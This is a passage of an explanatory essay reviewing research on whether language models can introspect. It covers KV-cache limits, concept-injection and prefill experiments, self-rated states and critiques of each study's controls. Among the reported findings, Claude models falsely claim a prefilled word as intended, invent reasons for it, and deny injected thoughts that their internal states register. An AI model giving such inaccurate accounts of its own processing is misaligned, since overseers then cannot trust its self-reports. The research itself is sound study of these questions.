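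Other designs remove the restriction. Fan and colleagues built a transformer in which every layer can read a mixture of all the layers at earlier positions. On a task that required tracking a position through 100 random moves on a grid, it scored 100%, compared with 68% for a standard transformer. Tirosh and colleagues feed a model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens back in as input, along with the chosen token. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, so the first layer can read, on its second pass, what the last layer produced on its first. The restriction holds there only if each pass through a layer counts as a new layer.

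### What the cache leaves out

The cache does not store attention weights, and later layers often can't recover them from what it does store. In the earlier example with "Tuesday to Thursday", the head gave "Tuesday" a weight of 0.090 and "Thursday" a weight of 0.245, and both had the value (1, 0). The output was (0.335, 0.665). Swapping the two weights would have given the same output. No later layer could compute from this output which day had the larger weight, so a self-account that named one would have to be based on other information.

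The head also cannot simply repeat the comparison, because its old keys are still in the cache but its old query is not. The head computed that query from the state after the layer below. A later position receives information about that state only from the head's own layer or a higher one, which is too late to affect the head's new query. The later token might happen to produce a similar query, or a higher layer might approximate the calculation, but either would be a reconstruction of the original comparison.

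The network's own weights are never an input either. They multiply the vectors in the residual stream, but their values don't appear there. Activations depend on the weights but don't uniquely determine them. For example, an activation of 6 could come from an input of 2 and a weight of 3, or an input of 3 and a weight of 2. If a model says it has a head for copying names in layer 30, the statement must be based on something it learned in training or on an inference from its own activity.

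The cache's contents reach later tokens in reduced form. For each token, Llama-3-70B caches 2,048 numbers per layer, while its residual stream has 8,192. The essay *skepticism about introspection in llms* adds that each attention head returns a weighted average. If a head attends equally to tokens that each have a value of 1, it returns 1 whether there are five tokens or ten.

The averaging in attention makes it hard for a model to count its own tokens, even though their number seems one of the simplest facts about its processing. According to the essay, models tested in 2024 were bad at saying how many tokens a short string contained. The author now attributes this partly to how attention works, but once saw it as strong evidence against introspection. Models can get around the averaging, for example by using the start token as a fixed reference, but they would have to learn to.

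### Remembering and rereading make the same predictions

The cache contains nothing that the model couldn't compute again from the text. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens so far, the cache is

$$C = F_\theta(t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

A company that runs a model can delete the cache between two messages and rebuild it when the user replies. As vgel and colleagues note, this makes no difference to the model.

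Suppose the model says, "I had settled on Thursday before I started writing." Its later layers might have read the cached state in which it had settled on the day, or it might have reread the note and worked out again what it would have answered. We can't tell which happened from an ordinary conversation, because both would normally produce the same reply. The same text always produces the same cache, apart from rounding, and any change to the text also changes the cache.

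A second copy of the model that had only read the transcript would have the same cache, so its report on how "it" had reached the answer would be as good as the original's.

The cache adds no information beyond the text and the weights together, but a human reader can't compute its keys and values from the text without the weights. So the cache could still give a model privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that an observer couldn't get from the text alone.

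The difference between consulting earlier processing and rereading the text is also one of degree. At a later token, the model can access earlier words only through the cache, so even rereading uses it. Entries in the lowest layers mostly identify the words, while those in higher layers hold more of what the model has computed from them. Lindsey describes a spectrum between recomputing from raw inputs and reading off an earlier intention. An experiment can show which cache entries a report depends on.

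An experimenter can test whether a model consults its earlier states or only rereads the text by changing the cache and keeping the text the same. The model's report on its earlier processing should change if it consults the changed states, and stay the same if it only rereads. The change has to preserve the cache entries that identify the words, since otherwise the model is in effect reading a different text.

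### A concept that is only in the cache

*Latent Introspection* uses this approach in its experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before they asked about the injected concept, so the model could detect it only through the cache. In the first message, they told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials. The preset reply was just a pair of brackets.

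In its written answers, the model denied that a thought had been injected. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel's earlier report on the work, quotes the model's reply after a "cat" injection: "There was no injected thought in my previous message". Without further help, the injection made "yes" so slightly more likely that almost nobody would notice by reading the answers.

The team then looked at earlier layers with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's residual stream as if that layer were the last. The injection ended at layer 42 of 64, but injected and normal runs began to differ only around layer 48. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% in the best conditions, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

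The written denials therefore understated what the model was representing. The researchers don't know why the signal fades. Post-training may discourage such claims, or a model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions. The logit lens can also mislead, because earlier layers may not represent words in the same form as the last layer.

The explanatory document that raised detection to about 40% consisted of the summary of Janus's argument and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. It hardly increased false alarms, so it did more than make the model more likely to answer "yes". Accuracy, the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, was about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. With this wording of the question, no other document raised accuracy above 57%, including one of the same length in meaningless Latin.

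Other results count against the idea that the model had learned from the document how to read its cache. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was between 68% and 84%, and it was highest with the meaningless Latin. That question is also easier, since a concept that is still active could lead directly to a "yes". In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, mainly because the model answered "yes" in 97% of the trials without an injection. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy with the same document was 89%, but it was about as high with other documents.

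A yes-or-no answer could come from a vague signal that something is unusual. For the test in which the model picked the concept from a list of nine, the researchers therefore measured the mutual information between the injected concept $X$ and the chosen one $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the model's choice, in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the injected concept is known. Their difference is 0 if the choices are unrelated to the injections and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ if the choices are always right. It was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 with the explanatory one. The latter is equivalent to narrowing nine candidates down to about four. The best of the 24 combinations of wording and document reached 1.66 bits, equivalent to about three candidates. It combined a poetic question about "echoes" with a text on the history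 of introspection in human psychology.

These figures come from layer 62, before the late drop, so they describe what the network represented rather than what it would have written. The near-perfect score for "programming" is inflated because that answer was partly a default guess. With the explanatory document, the model chose it 43% of the time on average across all nine injections. "Love" was right only 39% of the time, but the model chose it eight times as often after a "love" injection as it did on average.

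The experiment shows that the content of an earlier state can affect a later answer about that state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call this "concept-specific intervention reporting" and don't claim that the model monitors its own states. The injected pattern may persist in the cache and influence the choice from the list without the model representing it as a state of its own. The researchers also didn't test whether the model can tell an injection from a change to its input.

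### Words put in the model's mouth

A transformer computes the same keys and values for a word whether the model chose it or someone else inserted it into the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Since the cache has no record of who wrote the word, a model that is asked whether it meant to say it has to judge how likely it was to say it. It could do that by rereading the earlier text or by consulting what it had been about to say.

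Lindsey's test separates these possibilities. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually said it was an accident. In other trials, he injected the concept of bread into the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude then often accepted the word as its own, although the conversation's text was the same.

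Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting at layers slightly past the middle of the network clearly reduced how often Claude disowned the word. To check that the effect depended on the match, he also ran trials with no injection and trials with an unrelated word injected. Injecting the right concept after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, but many other Claude models showed some.

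So the answer "I meant to say that" depended on earlier internal states, but it was false, since Lindsey had chosen the word. Claude also made up reasons why bread had come to mind. A model's account of itself can depend on the right kind of internal state and still be wrong, because an experimenter can alter that state and the model can add details that don't come from it.

Lindsey suggests that attention heads could do the checking. The query would represent the word in the reply, the key would represent what the model had been about to say, and a poor match would lead the model to disown the word. The final prediction never enters the cache, so such a head would have to use a version of it from a lower layer. This is consistent with the effect's location near the middle of the network, but nobody has identified the heads in this experiment.

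I think the test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Injecting "bread" over the sentence may have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a natural reply. Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy out the sentence word for word, so it could still read the text. But its understanding of the sentence may have changed, and it may have judged the reply against that understanding rather than against a stored intention.

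In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) copied real cache entries from one prompt to another instead of using artificial vectors. They asked Llama-3.1-70B either to "Think of a food" or to "Describe haggis", and in both cases to explain why the food was interesting. The two prompts had the same number of tokens. After answering, the model had to say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

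When the researchers started the answer to the open question with "Haggis is", the model usually reported that its answer had been prefilled. Across five topics, the probability of such a report was between 56% and 99%. When they replaced the cached entries for the user's message with those from the matching specific prompt, the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. When the model had answered the open question freely, swapping in the entries from the specific prompt made it falsely report a prefill. This worked for all eight topics tested, but for three of them it failed when the swap began at the first word of the answer.

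The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the entries for the user's message when it has to report, rather than store a verdict as it reads its answer.

G. and Lindsey think those entries contain the model's intended topic, but the entries also contain the question. After the swap, the model may effectively be reading "Describe haggis", and an answer that begins with haggis would fit that question regardless of what the model had intended. Their experiment shows where the information behind the verdict is, but it distinguishes remembering from rereading less well than an injection that leaves the words readable.

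G. and Lindsey also compared the verdict with a signal that the model produces without being asked. Models trained as assistants predict the next token much more confidently when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. Part of this difference comes from an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was. A model could naturally use this representation to report a prefill, so the researchers split the effect of their swap into the part that lay in the directions for surprise and uncertainty and the part outside them. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect. The model has an internal signal that helps distinguish its own text from someone else's, but it doesn't use it when reporting whether the words were its own.

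## Reports on ordinary internal states, and whether the text alone explains them

Most of the descriptions that models give of themselves concern states that no experimenter has altered, such as how interested a model is in a conversation or which of two claims it believes. Because these states depend on the text the model has read, it could report them correctly either by consulting its internal state or by inferring them from the text, as an outsider would.

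Reports about sampling temperature show how the text alone can be enough. The temperature $\tau$ is a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. The system divides each token's logit $z_i$ by it before the final softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 1 but only 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 2, so high temperatures tend to produce stranger text.

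Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues describe in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) how Song and colleagues re-examined this result. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could also infer the temperature, and reflecting on itself did not make the first model more accurate. This is expected because temperature is applied after the last layer, so it can affect the network only through the chosen tokens, which the other model also saw.

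### Rival definitions of privileged access

Definitions of privileged access differ mainly in what they allow the outside observer to use.

Comsa and Shanahan require a causal connection between the internal state and the report, without involving an observer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, summarise two stricter proposals. Binder and colleagues (2024) require a model to predict its own behaviour better than another model can from the same information. Song and colleagues (2025) think a comparison with one other model is too weak, and require the self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

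The limit on compute matters because a third party with a copy of the weights could calculate any internal state exactly, so the comparison has to be with a method that uses less compute than running the whole model again.

| Definition | What a self-report must do | Does the temperature report pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Comsa and Shanahan | depend causally on the state it describes | yes, by way of the written sentence |
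| Binder and colleagues | beat another model with the same information | no |
| Song and colleagues | beat any third-party method that costs the same or less | no |
| Aoki and colleagues | use an internal state that an observer cannot reliably recover from the input and output texts | no |
| Singh and colleagues | use privileged access, and come from a state that represents another internal state | no |

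Singh and colleagues add the last requirement to exclude simple detectors. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It might always be right without representing the activations as activations. The requirement would also exclude a model that predicts its own answer by silently working out what it would say, although Binder's definition allows such a model.

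Access matters more than this extra requirement for matching words to components. Even a crude detector would give a user information about the network that the text does not. A report that an outsider could have written from the text adds no evidence about the network, for the same reason that "I attend to the relevant words" does not help to identify a transformer.

### Predicting labels made from the model's own activations

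Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested whether models can report a chosen direction in their own activations. They used short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. For each one, they averaged the residual stream $x_t^{(l)}$ at layer $l$ over the $n$ tokens, measured the average along a direction $w$, and turned the result into a label:

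$$s = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t^{(l)}\Big)\cdot w, \qquad \text{label} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s > c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The prompt contained many labeled descriptions, then a new one for the model to label. It included no explanation of what the labels meant.

Some labels came from the direction that best separated moral from immoral descriptions. Others came from principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples, and it learned the moral direction fastest. It did better on components that account for more of the variation. It did worse than an ideal observer with access to the activations. The researchers concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

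Part of their motivation was Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, which left out the "near 92" feature. The method could in principle use labels based on such a feature, but they tested only general directions in the residual stream. They leave attention head outputs and feed-forward activations to future work, so a correct label does not identify a component.

The task may not require access to the activations either. One description is "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and another has "hated" in place of "loved". A person who had never seen the activations could work out the rule from a few examples. A sentence's meaning affects the activations, and therefore the label, so the model could guess the label from the meaning without consulting the activations. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that their task reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

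Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels that are harder to guess. Their prompts contradict what the model has learned. One states that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked, although the correct answer is Paris. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's internal states, which they call belief dominance:

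$$\text{BD}(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_{i}\sum_{l} \psi\big(h_i^l, b\big)$$

Here $g$ is the model's reply, $|g|$ is its length in tokens, $L$ is the number of layers and $b$ is a candidate answer, such as "Paris". To find $\psi$, they copied the state $h_i^l$ at token $i$ and layer $l$ into an unrelated prompt that asks the model to talk about something, and let the model continue. $\psi$ is 1 if "Paris" appears in the continuations and 0 otherwise. A five-token reply from an 80-layer model has 400 such states. If "Paris" appears in the continuations for 100 of them, the belief dominance of "Paris" is 0.25.

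The researchers sorted these values into three groups, showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new prompts. Llama 3 70B predicted the right group 46% of the time for the correct answer's dominance and 54% of the time for the false answer's. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

### Classifiers that see only the words

Singh and colleagues tested whether these labels require any access to internal states. In one test, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before computing the moral direction. This still produced a definite direction in the activations, but it no longer matched anything in the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

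This suggests that the models had been using the meaning of the sentences. It does not directly contradict Ji-An and colleagues, who claimed only that models can report some directions. An arbitrary direction might not be one of them.

The principal components needed a different control, because they might have meanings that nobody has noticed. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the average of each description's token embeddings, taken before any attention head or feed-forward layer had acted. With 100 to 400 training examples, the classifiers matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B given the same number of examples in its prompt.

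For belief dominance, the classifiers received only the embeddings of two names, not the sentence that created the conflict. In one version, the names were the subject of the question and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome" for a question about France's capital. In the other, they were the correct and false answers.

| Accuracy at predicting the group | Llama 3 70B: correct answer | Llama 3 70B: false answer | Gemma 3 27B: correct answer | Gemma 3 27B: false answer |
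|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier: subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier: correct and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

This comparison favours the classifiers, which had 450 training examples against the models' 30. It shows that the names contain enough information to reach the models' accuracy, perhaps because models' beliefs are firmer about things that training text mentions often. The models' success is therefore not evidence of privileged access, although the comparison doesn't show how the models made their predictions.

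Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the internal state while keeping the text constant. They injected a hidden state that represented the false answer, and the model's predictions shifted towards that answer. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may estimate belief dominance from its representations of the names, and the injection changed one of those representations. The experiment shows that the representation affects the prediction, but a model that used only its representations of the names would respond the same way.

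### Keeping the text fixed

Aoki and colleagues designed a task in which the text should not reveal the target. They told a model to repeat one neutral sentence, such as a lukewarm remark from a film review, for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which it had to maximise. The score came from a classifier that detected positive or negative sentiment in the model's activations, but the prompt did not mention this. High scores went to positive activations in half of the comparison and to negative activations in the other half.

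This is harder than reporting a state, because the model has to find which state matters and then change it. The researchers also asked after each turn whether the sentence was positive or negative. They ran 120 tests, measuring both the activations and the models' answers across four models, three kinds of content (sentiment, morality and truth) and five layers.

After correction for the number of tests, the final result differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 tests. That is too many to attribute to chance, but all the effects were small. The 45 results were also unevenly distributed, with 24 in the sentiment tests and 19 in one model, Qwen3-8B. In the sentiment results for the middle layer, activations and answers became more positive over the turns even when the scores were random.

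The text may still explain part of the effect. If a sentence's activations drift towards the positive, the model is shown rising scores if it is rewarded for positivity and falling scores if it is rewarded for negativity. These changes in score could then make the model's activations more positive or negative. That would fit the concentration of results in the sentiment tests, but not the smaller number of results for morality and truth. The researchers say that failure on their task does not prove that the ability is absent.

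### Ratings from 0 to 9

A content self-account is easiest to compare with a measurement when it is a numeric rating. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was at each turn of 40 everyday conversations, with another model playing the user. They compared each rating with Llama's activations during its previous reply, measured along a direction for the same concept. They obtained the direction for happiness, for example, by contrasting replies written under "happy" and "sad" instructions.

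The ratings that a user would see were nearly useless. They took between 1.1 and 3.9 different values on average, depending on the concept, and the ratings for focus and impulsivity barely changed. The researchers therefore used the model's probabilities $P(i)$ for all ten digits:

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i)$$

If the model gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, it writes "7", but the expected rating is 7.4. The rank correlation between these expected ratings and the measured states was 0.40 for focus, 0.51 for impulsivity, 0.68 for happiness and 0.76 for interest. Random directions gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17. For every concept except focus, the correlation was already significant at the first turn, so a shared drift over the conversation can't fully explain it.

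But a conversation about good news could shift both the activations and the rating toward happiness. The random directions don't address this. A useful comparison would be an outsider's guess, after reading the same conversation, of how happy the assistant was.

A better control replayed the same conversations while adding the concept's direction to the activations. The ratings changed as expected for all four concepts, by as much as 3.2 points for focus between the strongest negative and positive settings. The text was the same, so the ratings must have depended on the activations. However, adding a direction that makes a model happier would probably also make its other answers more cheerful. The model may have given a higher rating for the same reason, without reading its internal state.

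Larger models gave mixed results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.93 for happiness and 0.96 for interest, but 0.07 for impulsivity and −0.23 for focus. The researchers left out two cases in which adding the direction moved the ratings the wrong way, and report that accuracy in the remaining cases rises with model size on average. The excluded cases may reflect poor measurements, but leaving them out also makes the trend look better.

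*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, explains why accurate ratings can't settle whether the text alone accounts for a model's reports. For any pattern of reports across prompts, one could construct a mechanism that produces the same pattern from the prompts alone. Only a change to the internal state can distinguish that mechanism from one that reads the state.

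In the submission's own experiment, three open models predicted what they would say if steered towards an emotion such as joy. When the prompt included sample answers produced under a different emotion, such as anger, the predictions moved towards those samples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was about 14% of the distance between the two kinds of answer. The models making the predictions had not been steered, so they had no such state to observe. The experiment therefore shows that examples in a prompt can influence a model's account of its own states, but it provides little evidence about reports on states the model is actually in.

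### "Loop" and "shimmer"

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) gives measurable definitions to figurative phrases that models use to describe themselves, such as "something loops", and reports that these phrases match what happens in the network.

The prompt calls for 1,000 numbered "pulls" in a single reply. In each pull, the model is supposed to examine what happens when it processes the question "what are you?" rather than answer it. It may invent words for what it finds, and it must end with one final word or none. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B reported "a brief pause in my processing" and named it "Cerebral Hiccup".

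Dadfar ran this prompt 50 times on Llama-3.1-70B and counted words related to "loop", including "recursive" and "circular". For each run, Dadfar also recorded the size of the residual stream at layer 5 for every token written, and calculated how well each value predicted the next:

$$r_1 = \operatorname{corr}\big(\lVert x_t \rVert,\ \lVert x_{t-1} \rVert\big)$$

This quantity is called lag-1 autocorrelation. Runs with more "loop" words tended to have higher autocorrelation, with a correlation of 0.44 (p = 0.002). "Loop" words therefore accounted for about 19% of the variation between runs.

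As a control, the model wrote 25 texts about things that loop, such as roller coasters and knitting. These contained about nine times as many "loop" words, but the correlation was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the word tracks the model's processing only when the model is examining itself.

The "shimmer" result comes from 70 pairs of runs, one normal and one in which Dadfar added a direction to the activations to encourage self-examination. "Shimmer" words, which include "flicker" and "glimmer", were absent from the normal runs. When the added direction produced more of these words, it also tended to cause a larger increase in the variation in activation size (a correlation of 0.36, p = 0.002). But most pairs showed almost no change in the number of "shimmer" words. In addition, the direction came from passages in which a smaller model had reported "glints" in its processing, so it might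 encourage similar words for that reason alone.

In Qwen 2.5-32B, other pairs of word groups and activation measures were correlated over 50 runs. "Mirror" and "expand" words correlated with slow oscillations in activation size (0.62 and 0.58), and "resonance" words with peak activation size (0.54). In ordinary descriptive texts, the same three correlations were −0.09, −0.14 and 0.16.

The control for "loop" is weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.05 in 25 texts is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.44. The standard test for a difference between two correlations gives

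$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.44) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.05)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{47} + \tfrac{1}{22}}} \approx 1.6$$

which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. The same calculation gives about 3.2 for "mirror", 3.1 for "expand" and 1.7 for "resonance". So the data support a difference between self-examination and description for two of Qwen's three words, but not clearly for "loop".

Five families of words and six statistics make 30 possible pairs for Llama. If none were related and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one reached p = 0.002 would still be about 6%. Dadfar answers that the study specified nine tests based on the meaning of the words, and that all nine remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. Dadfar also reports failed pairs and acknowledges not publicly registering the word families in advance.

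The meanings don't fit the statistics very well, though. Lag-1 autocorrelation, for example, doesn't measure repetition. It is −1 for activation sizes that alternate between 1 and 3, which repeat perfectly, and 1 for sizes that rise steadily and never repeat. It also isn't obvious why "mirror" should correlate with slow oscillations. Qwen used "loop" too, but the study's significant pairs for Qwen don't include it. Dadfar replicated only the general finding that some invented words correlate with some statistics. Qwen's correlations for "mirror" and "expand" are too strong to explain easily by the number of pairs tested, so they need another explanation if they don't reflect self-monitoring.

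**Repetitive text could cause both.** Some runs may become more repetitive than others. Repetitive text could contain more "loop" words and also make the activations more regular, especially in an early layer such as layer 5, where they still depend heavily on the latest words. If repetitiveness had a correlation of 0.66 with each, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.44 (0.66 × 0.66) between them.

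Dadfar answers the objection mainly with the control using descriptive texts, which were longer and contained more "loop" words. But essays about roller coasters may not become repetitive in the same way as a list of 1,000 numbered observations. Dadfar also checked ten ordinary words. The word "pull", which the prompt's format encourages the model to repeat, had a correlation of 0.40 with the same statistic. Dadfar explains that this word tracks the output's dynamics by design. That supports the objection, since a word that reflects the format correlated almost as strongly as "loop".

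Dadfar also found that a model's words can correlate with its activations when it isn't examining itself. "Surge" words correlated with peak activation size at 0.44 during self-examination and at 0.60 in descriptions of things like ocean waves, so Dadfar does not count these words as introspective.

Two experiments would help to separate the explanations. In the first, the model could write 1,000 numbered observations about a forest while researchers take the same measurements. Dadfar ran a similar forest prompt and found no introspective words, but did not measure activations in that part of the study. In the second, a different model could read Llama's transcripts. If its activations showed the same correlation with "loop", the text would be enough to explain the result.

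**The statistics are calculated over whole runs and don't identify any component.** Each run contributes one word count and one number summarizing its activations, although a run can be thousands of tokens long. A run would still count as a match if the model wrote "loop" in the first half and its activations were highly regular only in the second. Dadfar proposes checking whether the two coincide within a run, and breaking the effect down by attention head, but leaves both to future work. The residual stream at layer 5 is also a sum over many components, so even if the correlation is real, "loop" does not refer to any one of them. Dadfar says a match between words and activations is not the same as self-knowledge.

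### Reports about attention

Attention would be a good subject for a similar test because an experimenter can measure and change it. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues propose finding an internal variable that represents what the model is attending to, changing it, and observing whether the model's priorities and self-report change together. They are interested in machine consciousness, and they do not run the test in the paper.

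A simpler version could use two messages that contain the same door code, one from Priya and one from Omar. While the model writes the code, the experimenter blocks the answer position's attention to one message. The experimenter then removes the block and asks the model which message the code came from. Someone who had only read the conversation would have to guess, so a model that was right much more than half the time would have privileged access. The model might well fail, since the cache does not store attention weights. To succeed, it would need some trace of the sender in what the attention heads moved to the answer position.

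### Scoring explanations by activation patching

Researchers can also use activation patching to score free-text explanations, which are harder than ratings to compare with a measurement. For example, they can patch many places in the network and record how much each patch changes the answer and how much it changes the explanation. The explanation gets a high score if the same places matter for both.

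Suppose patches at three places change the probability of the answer by 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the probability of the explanation by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional, is 0.96.

A high score of this kind shows that the answer and the explanation depend on the same information, but the explanation can still be false. Claude's answer to 36 + 59 depended on the 6 and the 9, and its explanation mentioned those digits, so patches that changed them would probably affect the answer and the explanation. The explanation could score well even though it described carrying a one, which the model had not done.

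Running an interchange intervention on the step that the explanation names, such as the carried 1, is more informative. The experimenter has to find that step in the network first, and may fail even if the explanation is true.

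## Reports of planted concepts, and the heads and layers that produce them

Reports of planted concepts are easier to check than reports of interest or happiness, because the experimenter knows the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey ran the best-known test of this kind on nine Claude models.

Lindsey told the model that he was a researcher who could inject "thoughts" into its neural network. After the model's preset reply, "Ok", he asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In some trials he changed nothing. In others he added a vector for one of 50 words, such as "bread", to the residual stream. To make this vector, he recorded the residual stream at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over requests about other words. He added the vector from just before the question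 to the end of the reply, so it was still present during the answer, unlike in the experiments that changed only the cache.

A reply counted as a success if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the concept, and stayed coherent. The rule about order excluded replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one trial that failed for this reason, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

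Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, which used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. The released models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection.

Many of the failures were denials, some of which still mentioned the injected concept. After an "ocean" injection, Opus 4.1 said that it detected nothing and that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Very strong injections produced garbled text or confusion, such as a claim to see a speck of dust. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns like "justice" and "betrayal".

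### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of an internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

| Criterion | What the description must do | A description that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | be true of the state | Claude's claim that it carried a one in 36 + 59 |
| Grounding | change if the state changes | "I am a transformer", repeated from training |
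| Internality | depend on the state by a route other than text the model has written | recognising an obsession after several sentences about it |
| Metacognitive representation | come from an internal representation of the state itself | completing "I am thinking about" with "love" because an injection made that word likely |

A successful reply in the injection test is accurate. It is also grounded, because the model denies detecting a concept when given the same prompt without the injection. The rule about order is meant to ensure internality.

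Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth criterion is only indirect. A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so the network must process the vector further to produce that answer. Most later work has therefore focused more on how models detect an injection than on how they name the concept.

### Replications and a null result

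Only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations, so later studies used openly available models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injection in 39% of trials and gave no false positives.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Detection was most frequent at layer 30 in both, at 53.9% of coherent replies for Qwen3-235B and 31.7% for Llama-3.1-405B. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of coherent replies, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Neither model gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama only 50.

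In an independent attempt on the same Llama model, no reply in 400 trials with an injection met all of Lindsey's conditions. Weaker injections left the text coherent but without the concept, and stronger ones made the model repeat the concept in nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability to report injected concepts might come from the way Anthropic trains Claude.

The two Llama results conflict less than they appear to. The 400 trials used layer 84 of 126, and further tests used layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald also found little in that range. At layer 80, Llama named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies, which would give about three successes in 400 trials. The null result also came from a compressed version of the model and only two concepts. It is evidence against the ability at the layers tested, but weak evidence about layer 30.

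Training seems to affect whether a model can detect an injection. Without training as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B said "yes" in about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B at each published stage of its training. It began to distinguish the two kinds of trial only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Training on the preferred replies alone did not have this effect, and the researchers don't know why the pairs matter.

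Some training may also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations a direction associated with refusing requests, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. One explanation is that models learn to deny having thoughts at all, and that this habit usually overrides the signal from the injection.

### A general push towards "yes"

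An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest injection at the first layer raised the gap between the logits of "YES" and "NO" by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects had a correlation of 0.999.

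These injections raised the gap between the model's preferences for "YES" and "NO" by 3.19, but it started at −3.96, so the model would on average still have answered "NO". One measure put the model's detection accuracy at 97% because it counted any rise above the model's usual preference as a "yes".

Lindsey had tested for this in Opus 4.1 by injecting concepts before unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and the model did not answer "yes" more often. He also considered whether the model answers "yes" because that gives it a chance to talk about the concept. When he told it that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

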